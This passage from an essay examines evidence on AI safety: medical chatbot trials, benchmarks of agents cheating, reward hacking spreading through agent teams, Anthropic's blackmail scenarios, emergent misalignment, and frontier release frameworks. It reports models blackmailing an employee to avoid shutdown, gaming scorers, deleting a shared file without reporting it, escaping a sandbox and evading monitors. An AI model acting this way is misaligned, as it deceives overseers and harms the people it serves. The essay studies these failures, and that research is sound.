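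They also replaced the participants with another language model, told to act as a patient asking for help. These simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7 per cent of cases, far more often than real people. They were also unnaturally consistent, choosing the best action in either all ten attempts or none for 26 of the 30 combinations of scenario and model. In scenarios where the simulated patients scored ten points higher on choosing an action, real people tended to score only two or three points higher. The two groups' scores for naming conditions were unrelated across scenarios.

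A different simulation could still work. One built from transcripts of real patients, for example, might copy their omissions better. But someone would have to run trials with people to find out, and might have to repeat them when the models or the users changed.

Expert judgement of the conversations has problems too. For *How sensitive do we want AI to be?* (2026), two raters applied a scale for doctors' communication skills to twelve conversations from the study by Bean and colleagues. When a model failed to reply, one rater saw a technical fault and the other saw "hostile" behaviour. A technical fault is plausible, since Bean and colleagues had replaced 98 participants when models didn't respond.

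### What newer models have changed

All three models in the British study date from 2024, and much stronger ones are now available. Better models could close the gap if they asked the right questions without being told to. They could also widen it if they scored higher on tests but people kept leaving out the same symptoms.

The closest thing to a repeat is a trial in China that finished in July 2025. According to a registry record reproduced by Syfrah (2025), a website that tracks clinical trials, it aimed to recruit 6,360 members of the public. They gave a diagnosis and chose a level of care for one of 48 short cases, then consulted either a DeepSeek model or a search engine and answered again. Asking for an answer beforehand is an improvement because it shows how much each person learned from the tool. But the organisers planned to exclude anyone who finished in under six minutes with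 DeepSeek or under three minutes with the search engine. That could remove hasty users mainly from the DeepSeek group and make the model look more helpful. The record gives no results.

Other researchers have tested newer models without human participants. *CARE-Bench* cites an evaluation by Ramaswamy and colleagues (2026) in which the consumer product ChatGPT Health recommended too little urgency in 51.6 per cent of clear emergencies and too much in 64.8 per cent of cases that people could have managed at home. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) questioned how much of this failure in triage, or deciding how urgently someone needs care, was due to the form of the test. When five models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were given messages like those a patient would write instead of exam-style instructions, their accuracy rose from about 64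 to 70 per cent. The weights were the same in both conditions, so the format caused some of the errors, though the models still got nearly a third of the cases wrong with the patient-style messages.

Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late*, changed a product's instructions instead. They tested three models available in July 2026 on four cases written by doctors. Each case began with a vague message and revealed the danger later. For example, someone who blames food poisoning for their vomiting turns out to have diabetes and to have skipped an insulin injection. They ran each case on each model first with no special instructions and then with a short instruction to ask about urgent signs before giving advice.

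The models gave self-care advice before the patient had answered anything in 9 of 12 runs without the instruction and in none with it. They wrote a summary for the patient to show a clinician in 10 of 12 runs with the instruction and in none without it. But even with the instruction, only one of the three models asked the vomiting patient at the start about chronic illness or medicines, which was the decisive question. The instruction changed the order of the conversation far more reliably than it changed whether the models asked that question. The test used only four cases and no real patients, so it shows what an instruction can do but not how many people it would protect.

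Current models are therefore still sensitive to their setting, but these tests can't show whether ordinary people would now do better with a chatbot than with a search engine. A more capable model may already have closed much of the gap.

### Preparing the users

In *A community-codesigned LLM-powered chatbot for primary care*, a research group in China (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave 2,113 people the same chatbot and randomly assigned some of them to take a short online course before using it. Those who took the course scored 2.95 for health awareness, against 2.34 for the others.

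This is close to a pure test of whether users matter, and it found that they do. The reason is less clear because the course taught people about their health as well as how to talk to the chatbot. Some of them might have scored higher without using the chatbot at all. A group that took the course but never used the chatbot would have helped to separate the two effects.

Local residents had helped design both the chatbot and the course. *Building a primary care chatbot with people, not for them* describes an older woman who worried less about the AI being wrong than about not knowing how to begin, so the team made a short video on starting a conversation. Engineers played elderly patients struggling to describe their symptoms, and residents criticised the prototypes. During a pilot in a mountainous area, poor internet connections reduced the share of consultations completed to 40 per cent,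 so the team built a lighter version with some offline functions. Improving the model's medical knowledge would not have solved either problem.

Extra human help doesn't always improve results, however. Tao and colleagues (2026), in *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, tested a chatbot that took patients' histories before they saw a specialist. They randomly assigned 2,069 patients to use it alone, to use it with help from staff, or not to use it. Patients who used it alone had shorter consultations than those who didn't use it (3.14 minutes against 4.41) and found communication easier. Those who had help from staff did no better on these measures than those who used it alone.

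The same team compared its chatbot, designed with local stakeholders, with a version of the same model that it had trained further on local medical conversations. The version without the extra training did better in clinical decision-making. This hints that asking local people what a tool should do can achieve more than training a model to copy local doctors, including their mistakes.

Consultation time and ease of communication measure usefulness rather than safety. A specialist could save a minute because the chatbot summarised the history well, or because the summary discouraged a question that would have revealed something serious. Users' approval is also an unreliable measure of safety, as the GPT-4o update showed. In *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025), 130 participants preferred a chatbot that asked them for more context over the model it was based on. The questions might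 well make the chatbot safer, but the participants' preference doesn't show that.

### A safety net for clinicians in Nairobi

Medical training doesn't guarantee that someone will use a model well. Bean and colleagues cite a study in which radiologists read chest X-rays no better with AI than without it, and did worse than the AI alone either way. Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, changed its software after meeting a similar problem. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who have three years of academic training and a year's internship.

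*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes AI Consult, a tool Penda introduced in February 2024 that let clinicians click a button to get a language model's comments on a patient's record. Penda's quality team checked 100 randomly chosen responses, gave 85 of them one of the top two ratings on a five-point scale, and found none unsafe. But clinicians used the tool in only about 60 per cent of visits, and they often ignored correct advice.

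In the version that Penda launched in January 2025, the model automatically checks what the clinician has written whenever they move on from an important field in the record, such as the diagnosis. A green tick means no concerns, a yellow bell means there is advice the clinician may open, and a red alert is a pop-up they must acknowledge before continuing.

Much of the redesign depended on knowing how a consultation works. Penda considered running the check when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the clinician had usually explained the plan and found it awkward to take back. Early versions showed a red alert whenever part of the patient's history was missing. These alerts were medically reasonable, but obeying them all would have changed how the clinics worked too much, and people who see too many alerts stop reading them. Penda kept the red alert for missing vital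 signs, such as temperature and pulse, and relaxed the rule for missing history. It also judged that fast answers mattered more than the better reasoning of slower models, because the clinician needed the advice before the patient left.

Korom and colleagues then compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without the new version. Independent doctors who reviewed visit records found 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 per cent fewer treatment errors among clinicians with the tool. The effect grew after Penda began encouraging clinicians to use it. Because the tool ran on GPT-4o throughout, this is good evidence that how an organisation introduces a model affects the results. But Penda was still adjusting the tool during the early period, so encouragement may not explain all of the increase.

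Several of the researchers worked for Penda or OpenAI, which both had an interest in a good result, so the independent doctors' ratings were a useful check. GPT-4.1's ratings of the visits showed 19 per cent fewer diagnostic errors and 22 per cent fewer treatment errors, both larger reductions than the doctors found. In follow-up calls, 3.8 per cent of patients whose clinician had the tool said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3 per cent of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

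### Fewer errors without clearly better outcomes

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a later randomised trial by a team that included some of the same people. It covered 9,691 patients and 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics between April and July 2025. The researchers randomised clinicians instead of patients because a clinician who had learned something from an alert would still know it when treating the next patient.

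The main measure was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with the same symptoms, needing unplanned care elsewhere, or being harmed by something like a missed diagnosis. Six Kenyan family doctors judged the cases without knowing which group the clinician belonged to. Treatment failed for 2.2 per cent of patients whose clinician had AI Consult and 2.0 per cent of the others.

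The two groups' patients weren't spread evenly among the clinics, which may be why those percentages make the tool look slightly harmful. One clinic treated 1,088 patients from the AI group and 401 from the control group, while another treated 90 and 585. If failures are more common at some clinics, this imbalance alone could produce a small difference. After adjusting for the clinic and the clinician, Agweyu and colleagues estimated that the odds of failure were 23 per cent lower with the tool. The uncertainty range is from 45 per cent lower to 8 per cent higher, so the trial didn't establish any effect on patients.

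The records did improve. In a review of 2,000 visits, clinicians with the tool had 1.71 times the odds of recording an appropriate treatment plan, and a similar advantage for diagnoses. Some of this improvement may be the model's writing, because clinicians could copy its suggestions into the record. The doctors also reviewed 1,000 cases in which the tool had shown a red alert. They considered 91.8 per cent of the advice definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, but even after the redesign, clinicians followed it fully in only 19.5 per cent of cases. In 71.6 per cent of cases, the doctors thought the clinician's decision about whether to follow the advice was unjustified.

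Fewer errors may not produce a visible benefit. Korom and colleagues found one fewer treatment error for every 13.9 visits, or about 72 fewer per 1,000 visits. Most errors in primary care do no harm within two weeks, since many infections clear up whatever the clinician prescribes and untreated high blood pressure can take years to cause a stroke. If, say, one error in 20 would have led to a treatment failure, preventing 72 errors would prevent 3.6 failures per 1,000 patients.

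The trial was too small to detect an effect of that size. Its planners had aimed for 9,000 patients, enough for a good chance of detecting a drop in failures from 20 per 1,000 to 10. Halving the difference to be detected roughly quadruples the number of patients needed, so detecting a drop from 20 to 15 would take more than 40,000 on the same assumptions. The researchers estimate that detecting a modest difference in rare events, such as hospital admissions and deaths, would take more than 100,000.

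The same arithmetic limits what the trial can show about safety. There were 27 hospital admissions and six deaths, and independent reviewers attributed none of them to the tool. Agweyu and colleagues call the tool safe in their summary, but they warn that the lack of a difference isn't evidence that care with it is as safe as care without it. If the tool seriously harmed one patient in 5,000, there would be about a 39 per cent chance of seeing no such case among the 4,693 patients in the AI group's analysis. Penda handles over 1,000 visits a day, so at that rate, if every clinician used the tool, it would seriously harm someone about every five days.

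Clinicians filled almost every role in these studies. They helped redesign the tool, the trial tested their behaviour, and other doctors judged the results. Patients mostly supplied data on outcomes, through follow-up calls and a survey of 826 patients, in which satisfaction was the same in both groups. They never saw the tool's screen and couldn't have said whether an alert had helped them.

### Novices in a laboratory

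In medicine, people miss out on help when they do worse with a model than the model does alone, but the same gap may protect the public when the concern is misuse. Models do well on written biology tests, which has raised fears that they could help untrained people do dangerous laboratory work.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a trial in which 153 people with little laboratory experience worked alone on five tasks for eight weeks. The researchers randomly assigned each person either internet access or leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters. In the group with models, 5.2 per cent completed the whole workflow, compared with 6.6 per cent in the internet group, a difference that chance could easily explain.

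*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that novices with models were about four times as accurate on computer-based tests as those without. Judging by that result alone, people would probably have expected models to help much more at the bench than the laboratory trial showed. But so few people in either group finished the practical work that the trial can't rule out a modest benefit, and newer models might help more than those of mid-2025.

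## Tests that keep the task fixed and change the model

Some models behave much better than others when given the same job, which would not happen if only the setting mattered. In December 2026 Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models for harmful behaviour, published *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which compares how often 20 models cheat on ordinary tasks. It reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 per cent of runs. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8 per cent on the same 25 scenarios, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026). A gap of that size under equal conditions is strong evidence for the model view, at least in its moderate form.

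### How Gray Swan counts cheating

Gray Swan measures reward hacking, as when a cleaning robot disables its own vision so that it will find no mess. Faisal lists three forms: tampering with whatever scores the task, reaching the goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected. In one example, an agent had to free up space in a build cache, a store of files shared by several programming teams. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report.

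The scenarios use 11 environments, and each model attempts every variant five times, since a model that behaves well once may cheat on the next attempt. Its score is the share of runs with cheating, averaged over the 25 scenarios. This average can hide a high rate in one scenario. A model that cheated one time in five in a single scenario and never in the other 24 would score 0.8 per cent, but someone whose work resembled that scenario should expect a rate nearer 20 per cent.

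| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The uncertainty range for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2 to 7.8 per cent, so the test can't reliably rank the best few models. The gap between Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 3.8 Flash, however, is very unlikely to be due to chance. Google made both, so the developer alone doesn't explain the spread. It is still relevant, because the seven lowest scores all belong to models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

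A supporter of the institutional view could reply that a model's habits result from its developer's decisions about training. That is a fair explanation, as with Anthropic's flawed training environments, but the habits are part of the model's weights, so customers still get them.

This matters most to a customer who runs an open-weight model, one that anyone can download. Zico Kolter, a co-founder of Gray Swan, told TechCrunch that a business hosting such a model for its staff wants to know that it is reasonably well aligned by default (interview reproduced in Ukrainian in InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти*, 2026). The business also has to provide any filters and monitoring itself. The four open-weight models in the comparison cheated in 16.6 to 44.1 per cent of runs.

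Gray Swan tests 17 things, including cheating. GPT-6.2 Astra also resisted attempts to get help with chemical and biological weapons better than Gemini 4 Neon did. For chemical weapons, 1.4 per cent of attempts succeeded with Astra and 5.7 per cent with Neon. For biological weapons, the figures were 2.9 and 6.2 per cent. On these three measures, Astra resembles model C, which did better in every setting tested in the invented clinic-and-home table.

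The models rank differently on indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that an agent will read. Two Google models, Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon, did best. Attackers given 15 attempts had a 2.3 and 2.5 per cent chance of success against them, compared with 94.3 per cent against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Claude models were close behind Google's. A firm whose agents read email from strangers might sensibly choose a different model from a firm whose agents only tidy its own files.

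### The same models with other instructions and other company

Gray Swan's comparison varies the model. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026), a study at the security firm Dreadnode, varies the instructions as well. It tested 22 models on the same 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions, for a total of 1,518 runs. With the ordinary instructions, the rate of cheating was 33.0 per cent, and only one model never cheated. Under the strictest instructions, which listed the forbidden behaviours and warned that cheating would mean automatic failure, the rate was 8.5 per cent.

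That is a large effect from a few sentences, which a customer can add without changing the model's weights. But the effect varied between models. Eight still passed some tasks by cheating under the strictest instructions, and four seemed to cheat more often when warned. Some of those increases may be chance, since each model had only 23 runs under each set of instructions. The results suggest that a buyer should test the model and the instructions together, because a warning that reduces cheating in one model may have little effect on another.

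Kouremetis also found that cheating distorts tests of ability. With the ordinary instructions, models passed 41.5 per cent of the tasks on average, but only 26.1 per cent without cheating. A company that used the higher figure to decide how dangerous a model's hacking skills were would be partly measuring the model's willingness to cheat.

Britain's AI Security Institute got a similar result the same month when it tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five cheated and that most did not admit it when asked. Asking whether a model ever cheats is evidently a poor way to tell models apart. Comparing how often they cheat is more useful, provided the tasks resemble the ones a buyer has in mind.

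An agent's setting also includes other agents. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with six leading models and 20,111 agents. The agents could see a shared record of their teammates' work. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate do it. When the record showed that a cheat had been accepted, 94 per cent of the agents that saw it also cheated. Most agents copied a cheat even when it was marked as rejected.

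The effect also carried over to new tasks. When Vaid moved agents to a new problem with an empty record, 70 per cent of those that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32 per cent of those that had earlier seen an empty record. In networks of 256 agents, 44 per cent of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the others. The agents were not retrained, so these differences came from what they had read. This makes Redwood Research's worry about misalignment spreading during use more concrete. Faisal reports that in the July attack on Hugging Face, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that should have been isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board while looking for ways to deceive the scorer.

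A model that scores low in Gray Swan's test could therefore still cheat a lot in a company that runs agents in teams. The models might rank in the same order there, but only a test with teams could show that.

### Whether a habit carries over

Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, quotes the claim that cheating when little is at stake is a warning about settings where the stakes are higher. The claim has some support from Anthropic research from August 2026, mentioned by InternetUA, in which models that had learned to cheat during training went on to more serious misbehaviour.

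A model that behaves well in a test may not behave well elsewhere. The most detailed evidence comes from *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), by Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic. They started from fictional dilemmas that tempt a model to do something wrong. In one, a model handling a company's email learns that an employee is about to shut it down and that he is having an affair. Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed him. Other dilemmas offered the chance to sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

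Kutasov and colleagues first tried the obvious remedy of training on more dilemmas of the same kind. They had Claude generate thousands of them, kept the transcripts in which the model resisted the temptation, and trained Claude Sonnet 4 on those. They then tried two variations. In one, the model discussed the ethics of the choice before refusing. In the other, a user faced the dilemma and the model gave advice. The table gives the average rate of misbehaviour on the three kinds of test dilemma and the amount of training text in tokens (words or pieces of words).

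| Extra training | Amount | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, good behaviour | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, good behaviour with ethical reasoning | 30 million | about 3% |
| The same, with more examples | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users about their own dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The models in the last two rows did equally well on these tests, but their results differed on a separate set of automated audits covering a wider range of misbehaviour. Training on dilemmas like those in the test did not reduce misbehaviour in the audits, while the model trained to give advice had the best overall result. Similarly, when Anthropic trained its commercial model Claude Sonnet 4.5 on dilemmas resembling the test, the model's rate of blackmail fell almost to zero, but it still misbehaved far more often in unfamiliar situations than Claude Opus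 4.5, which had not had that training.

Kutasov and colleagues conclude that training on test-like cases is risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without removing much of it. A buyer who compared only blackmail rates would have thought the two products about equally safe. This risk is also a good reason for Gray Swan's practice of keeping its test items private, so that they stay out of training data.

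Other kinds of training carried over as well. Claude's constitution is Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. Training on documents about the constitution, together with stories in which AIs behave admirably, reduced the rate of blackmail in one experiment from 65 to 19 per cent, although none of the stories was specifically about blackmail. Kutasov and colleagues suspect that the model had been treating the test as the start of a dramatic story and playing the AI as science fiction portrays AIs. Consistent with this, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Because the disposition to behave well weakened when the name in the instructions changed, it is less reliably a property of the weights than the strong model view implies.

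Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge limits to their study. They worked mostly with Anthropic's smaller models, they can't rule out harmful behaviour in scenarios nobody has tried, and they don't believe these methods would stop a model from learning to cheat in training that rewards cheating. Because of the last limit, a buyer can learn little about Gray Swan's build cache from good results on blackmail.

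Seven months later Jack Lindsey, of the Anthropic team that studies how models work internally, gave a gloomier assessment in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026). Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is a judgement from experience, with no rate that anyone could check. It is compatible with the May results, since a few methods can carry over well to new settings even if most attempts don't. Together they suggest that developers can sometimes produce good behaviour that carries over, but can't yet count on it.

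Lindsey also expects that tests based only on what a model writes and does will catch less in future, because newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. His team wants to inspect the model's internal activity as well, which requires specialists in machine learning.

### A narrow lesson with wide effects

Training a model to behave badly in one narrow task can also make it behave badly in unrelated ones. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with code and the assistant supplies insecure code without saying so. On eight selected questions unrelated to programming, the trained model gave misaligned answers about 20 per cent of the time, and the original GPT-4o never did. Some answers proposed that AI should enslave people, and others gave dangerous advice. A later version in *Nature*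 (2026) reports the effect in several models, with misaligned answers in as many as half of cases.

In the comparison groups, training on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did training on the same flawed code when the user had asked for it for a class on computer security. The flawed code alone therefore can't have caused the effect, which depended on whether writing the code amounted to harming an unsuspecting user.

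This fits the May results, in which Kutasov and colleagues got much more from examples that explained good behaviour than from examples that merely displayed it. Here, the model seems to have generalised more from an action's apparent purpose than from the action itself. This is a hint about what carries over, but nobody can fully explain it, so developers can't yet use it as a rule.

Emergent misalignment supports the model view because it is a clear case of a fault that spreads beyond the setting where it arose, in this case to conversations about dinner parties and boredom. A hospital that retrains a model on its own letters to patients therefore can't assume that only the letters the model writes will change, and it would need to repeat tests that the original developer had already run. The setting still had some influence, as the retrained GPT-4o misbehaved more when asked to answer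 in a form that resembled code.

### Failures that already have a test

Once a failure has a reliable test, reducing it may soon take very little human work. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 work as alignment researchers. Each agent took one failure, such as deception or sycophancy, searched the literature and proposed a training method. It tried the method on a small model for about half an hour, then used the benchmark scores to improve the method. The agents had to preserve most of the model's general ability, because a model could otherwise avoid deception by refusing every request.

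The agents' best methods substantially reduced the targeted behaviour across ten failures. The improvements held up on a benchmark the agents had not trained against, in longer conversations designed to draw out misbehaviour, and in models up to 4.7 times as large. Chen and colleagues also gave 28 experienced researchers up to eight hours each to devise methods for the same benchmarks, and the agents' best methods outperformed theirs. Giving the agents the researchers' ideas at the start did not improve the results.

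This is more carry-over than Lindsey's remark suggests, but the new settings were fairly close to the old ones. Anthropic acknowledges that such audits are only proxies for real-world misbehaviour. Commercial models also go through extensive further training on other tasks, and Anthropic acknowledges that nobody tested whether the gains would survive it.

The comparison with the 28 researchers also affects who is worth consulting. Chen and colleagues chose these failures partly because a benchmark measures whether a fix has worked, so no fallible human has to judge it. But fallible people had already decided what counted as deception or flattery when they wrote the benchmark. If agents can do more of the training work, writing good tests will make up more of the work left for people. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy in April 2025, so an automated researcher would have had no score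 to improve.

### Who decides what counts as cheating

Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, defines reward hacking as satisfying a task's checks while violating its intent. A program can verify the checks, but people who set tasks often leave their intent unstated because their colleagues would know it. Efroni warns that human inspectors and AI judges can both be unreliable at spotting violations, and so plants shortcuts in the tasks. A program can detect when an agent takes one of these shortcuts, although somebody has to decide beforehand what counts as a shortcut.

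The harm from deleting the file in the build cache, for example, depends on the team. Some teams let anyone clear the cache because a program can recreate whatever is missing, while in others a deletion could delay a release by a day. An engineer who runs such systems could say which is more common and how serious the mistake was. It is also unclear whether the deletion should be called reward hacking. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 unverified user reports of agents misbehaving. An AI model sorted the reports into overlapping categories, labelling only 6.0 per cent as reward hacking, compared with 17.2 per cent as destructive actions and 43.4 per cent as overeagerness. Under that scheme the deletion might well count as destructive or overeager, and a company that looked only at cheating scores would miss most of what users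 complain about.

Suppose a hospital asks an agent to clear a backlog of unread blood tests, and the agent marks every normal result as read. In one clinic this is the approved procedure, but in another a doctor has to look at each result, because a value in the normal range can still be a bad sign if the patient's value was much higher last month. A nurse from the second clinic would immediately call the agent's shortcut cheating, while a test designer without clinical experience might record it as a success.

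Purposes other than prediction also influence which scenarios researchers choose. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, quotes a member of Anthropic's alignment team who said the blackmail exercise was meant to give policymakers results "visceral enough to land with people". A vivid scenario can reveal a real disposition, but there is no reason to expect it to resemble the situations where most harm will occur. Models can do well on a test even when their scores have little relation to how well people do when using them, as Bean and colleagues found with medical exam questions.

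Sometimes the right answer is disputed. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* describes four case studies from July 2026 in which leading models sabotaged code, assisted fraud, falsified labels used for monitoring AI, and coached whistleblowers. Few people would defend the fraud, but an employment lawyer would want to know what the employer had done, what the model had advised and whether the law protected the whistleblower before calling the coaching misbehaviour.

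Gray Swan's own researchers write its benchmarks, while the thousands of outsiders in its public competitions supply attacks. Keeping the test items private protects the results from developers who might train on them, but it also means that a nurse or a lawyer can't notice that a scenario is unrealistic. Gray Swan could reduce that problem by showing the scenarios in confidence to people who do those jobs.

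The scores also don't show how much cheating is tolerable. Even if agents cheated on only 0.8 per cent of tasks, a company that gave them 10,000 such tasks a day would have about 80 cases of cheating daily. That matters more if each case is a blood test left unread than if each wastes ten minutes of a programmer's time.

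## What laws, company frameworks and safety cases treat as the thing to be made safe

Gray Swan can measure how often an agent cheats, but someone else has to decide whether to release it. Laws and company policies determine who makes that decision and whether it is about a model, a particular use of it, or a company's own procedures. What the decision is about affects who makes it, since documents that cover only a model's capabilities tend to leave the decision to people who build and test models.

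### From threshold to release

A *frontier safety framework* is a developer's published policy that links what a model can do to the safeguards it needs. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) concentrates on three abilities: helping people make biological or chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and speeding up AI research. For each, it describes two levels. A model at the High level would make an existing danger significantly worse, so it needs safeguards before release. A model at the Critical level would create a new kind of danger, so it needs safeguards during development as well. The framework does not yet specify the safeguards for the Critical level, and it requires OpenAI to halt development of any Critical model until it has specified them.

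OpenAI tracks an ability this closely only if it meets five criteria. The ability must be measurable and have a plausible route to causing harm. The harm must be severe, meaning death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It must also be new (impossible on the same scale with the tools of 2021) and either immediate or impossible to remedy. A chatbot that misses strokes one patient at a time would probably fail the last criterion, because the company could correct it once somebody noticed the pattern. OpenAI has other safety measures for lesser harms.

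On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out the Critical level for an unreleased model, Astra. A model reaches this level if, for example, it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and build working attacks on them without human help. OpenAI stopped any internal work with Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules.

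OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) followed on 18 August. Because of Astra and the July attack on Hugging Face, the company had paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks, and it was still holding back its largest planned training run. Smaller-scale training continued. Automated monitors now checked the models' reasoning and actions, using roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as the work they were checking.

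On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) concluded that Astra had reached the Critical level and that its safeguards were good enough for release. The Critical rating rested partly on expert tests in which Astra escaped from a well-defended browser and ran commands on the computer underneath. To support its conclusion about the safeguards, OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests designed to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59 per cent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation based on the Hugging Face attack, Sol targeted the surrounding systems in 56 per cent of tests and Astra never did. Only a small group of testers would get access to Astra's most advanced cyber abilities at first.

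OpenAI released the model two days later. OpenAI acknowledges in its *Safety overview* (2026) that Astra is harder to monitor than Sol and could sometimes evade the company's monitors when testers told it to try.

The threshold concerned the model, but the safeguards covered all three places where people locate safety. OpenAI trained the model to refuse, added monitors to the system, and limited who could use it for what. This approach differs from the strong model view. However, OpenAI still made the decision internally. Its Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, the company's leaders accept or reject it, and a committee of the board oversees them. They must judge whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, but no one can tell from that phrase whether refusing 91.5 per cent of requests is sufficient. Because OpenAI published both verdicts together, Astra was also never officially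 Critical while its safeguards were officially inadequate. The rule about halting would have applied most clearly in that situation.

### Lines that the developer can move

At Anthropic, the chief executive and a designated member of staff decide whether an assessment of catastrophic risk is adequate and whether to go ahead. If the case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that other companies' AI poses the danger anyway, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) also requires approval from the board and from a trust that helps oversee the company. Every risk report must explain whether the benefits of Anthropic's models justify their risks. The people who run the company that sells the models make this judgement, which no test of a model can settle.

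The policy requires an external review when a report covers a highly capable model and the public version leaves out important information. Reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic and significant experience in testing AI for dangerous abilities and tendencies. An epidemiologist or emergency planner without that experience would not qualify, although either might know more about how a society weighs a small chance of disaster.

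Deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold takes judgement. Anthropic concluded, "with some uncertainty", that Claude Mythos 5.1 could help someone with basic technical training make a known biological or chemical weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed for a new one. In May, Anthropic (2026) revised its threshold for new weapons to fit the danger better. Such changes may well be improvements, since a company that finds it has measured the wrong thing should stop measuring it, but the company is changing a limit that it has to stay within itself.

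According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research institute GovAI, Anthropic has also dropped its earlier commitment to pause if it couldn't put adequate protections in place in time. The current policy separates what the company will do whatever other developers do from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic's reason is that if one careful developer paused while the others carried on, the least careful would set the pace. It would prefer third parties to decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe and whether those arguments are good enough.

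### Whether a boundary makes anyone safe

In November 2026 Shubhendra Pal Singhal, a computer scientist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, argued in *The Conscience Fallacy* that documents like these provide security but label it safety. Security is judged against the owner's policy, and safety against society's tolerance of risk. A security policy often protects one component, while safety covers the whole system, including its people and foreseeable misuse. Security work has no natural end because attackers keep adapting, but safety work can stop once the remaining risk is tolerable, until conditions change.

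Singhal gives the example of a gun, which is secure if only its owner can open the safe it is kept in. Whether people in a society get shot depends on laws, training, liability and norms.

The "conscience" of the title is the judgement that developers train into a model. Singhal traces it to the people who produced the data, ranked the model's answers, wrote its guiding principles and set the thresholds for testing it. Saying that a model "went rogue" leaves those people out, so he wants incident reports to cover who made the decisions as well as what the model did. A report on the false murder tip in Philadelphia would then cover who approved a test on live websites with instructions that allowed the model to use forms.

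Singhal accepts that model-level safeguards are necessary. The objection he considers strongest is that the frameworks already assess risk in deployment and make people in the company responsible for it. Astra supports this objection, since OpenAI considered who would use the model and restricted their access, which is hard to describe as guarding a single component. Singhal replies that the developer still selects the risks, sets the thresholds and approves its own safeguards. That is true of Astra and supports the contrast about standards, but the contrast about scope no longer describes the frameworks as well as it once did.

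California's elected legislature could have set the thresholds itself, but it left them to developers. Someone could argue in defence of the frameworks that society has therefore chosen this arrangement, especially as the international definition of tolerable risk doesn't specify who speaks for society. But legislators who require a company to have a threshold have not considered whether the one it chooses is acceptable. They have delegated that decision to the company, though they could take it back.

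### Europe regulates uses and models separately

The European Union's AI Act is a harder test for Singhal's argument because part of it reaches the people who use AI. One track covers high-risk uses, which PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act* says include biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, law enforcement and border management. An employer that uses a model to rank job applicants comes under these rules, but someone who asks the same model to plan a holiday does not. *The Conscience Fallacy* explains that organisations deploying a high-risk system must follow its instructions for use and assign human oversight to people with the competence and authority to exercise it. In a recruitment office, that could mean an experienced recruiter who can reject the ranking.

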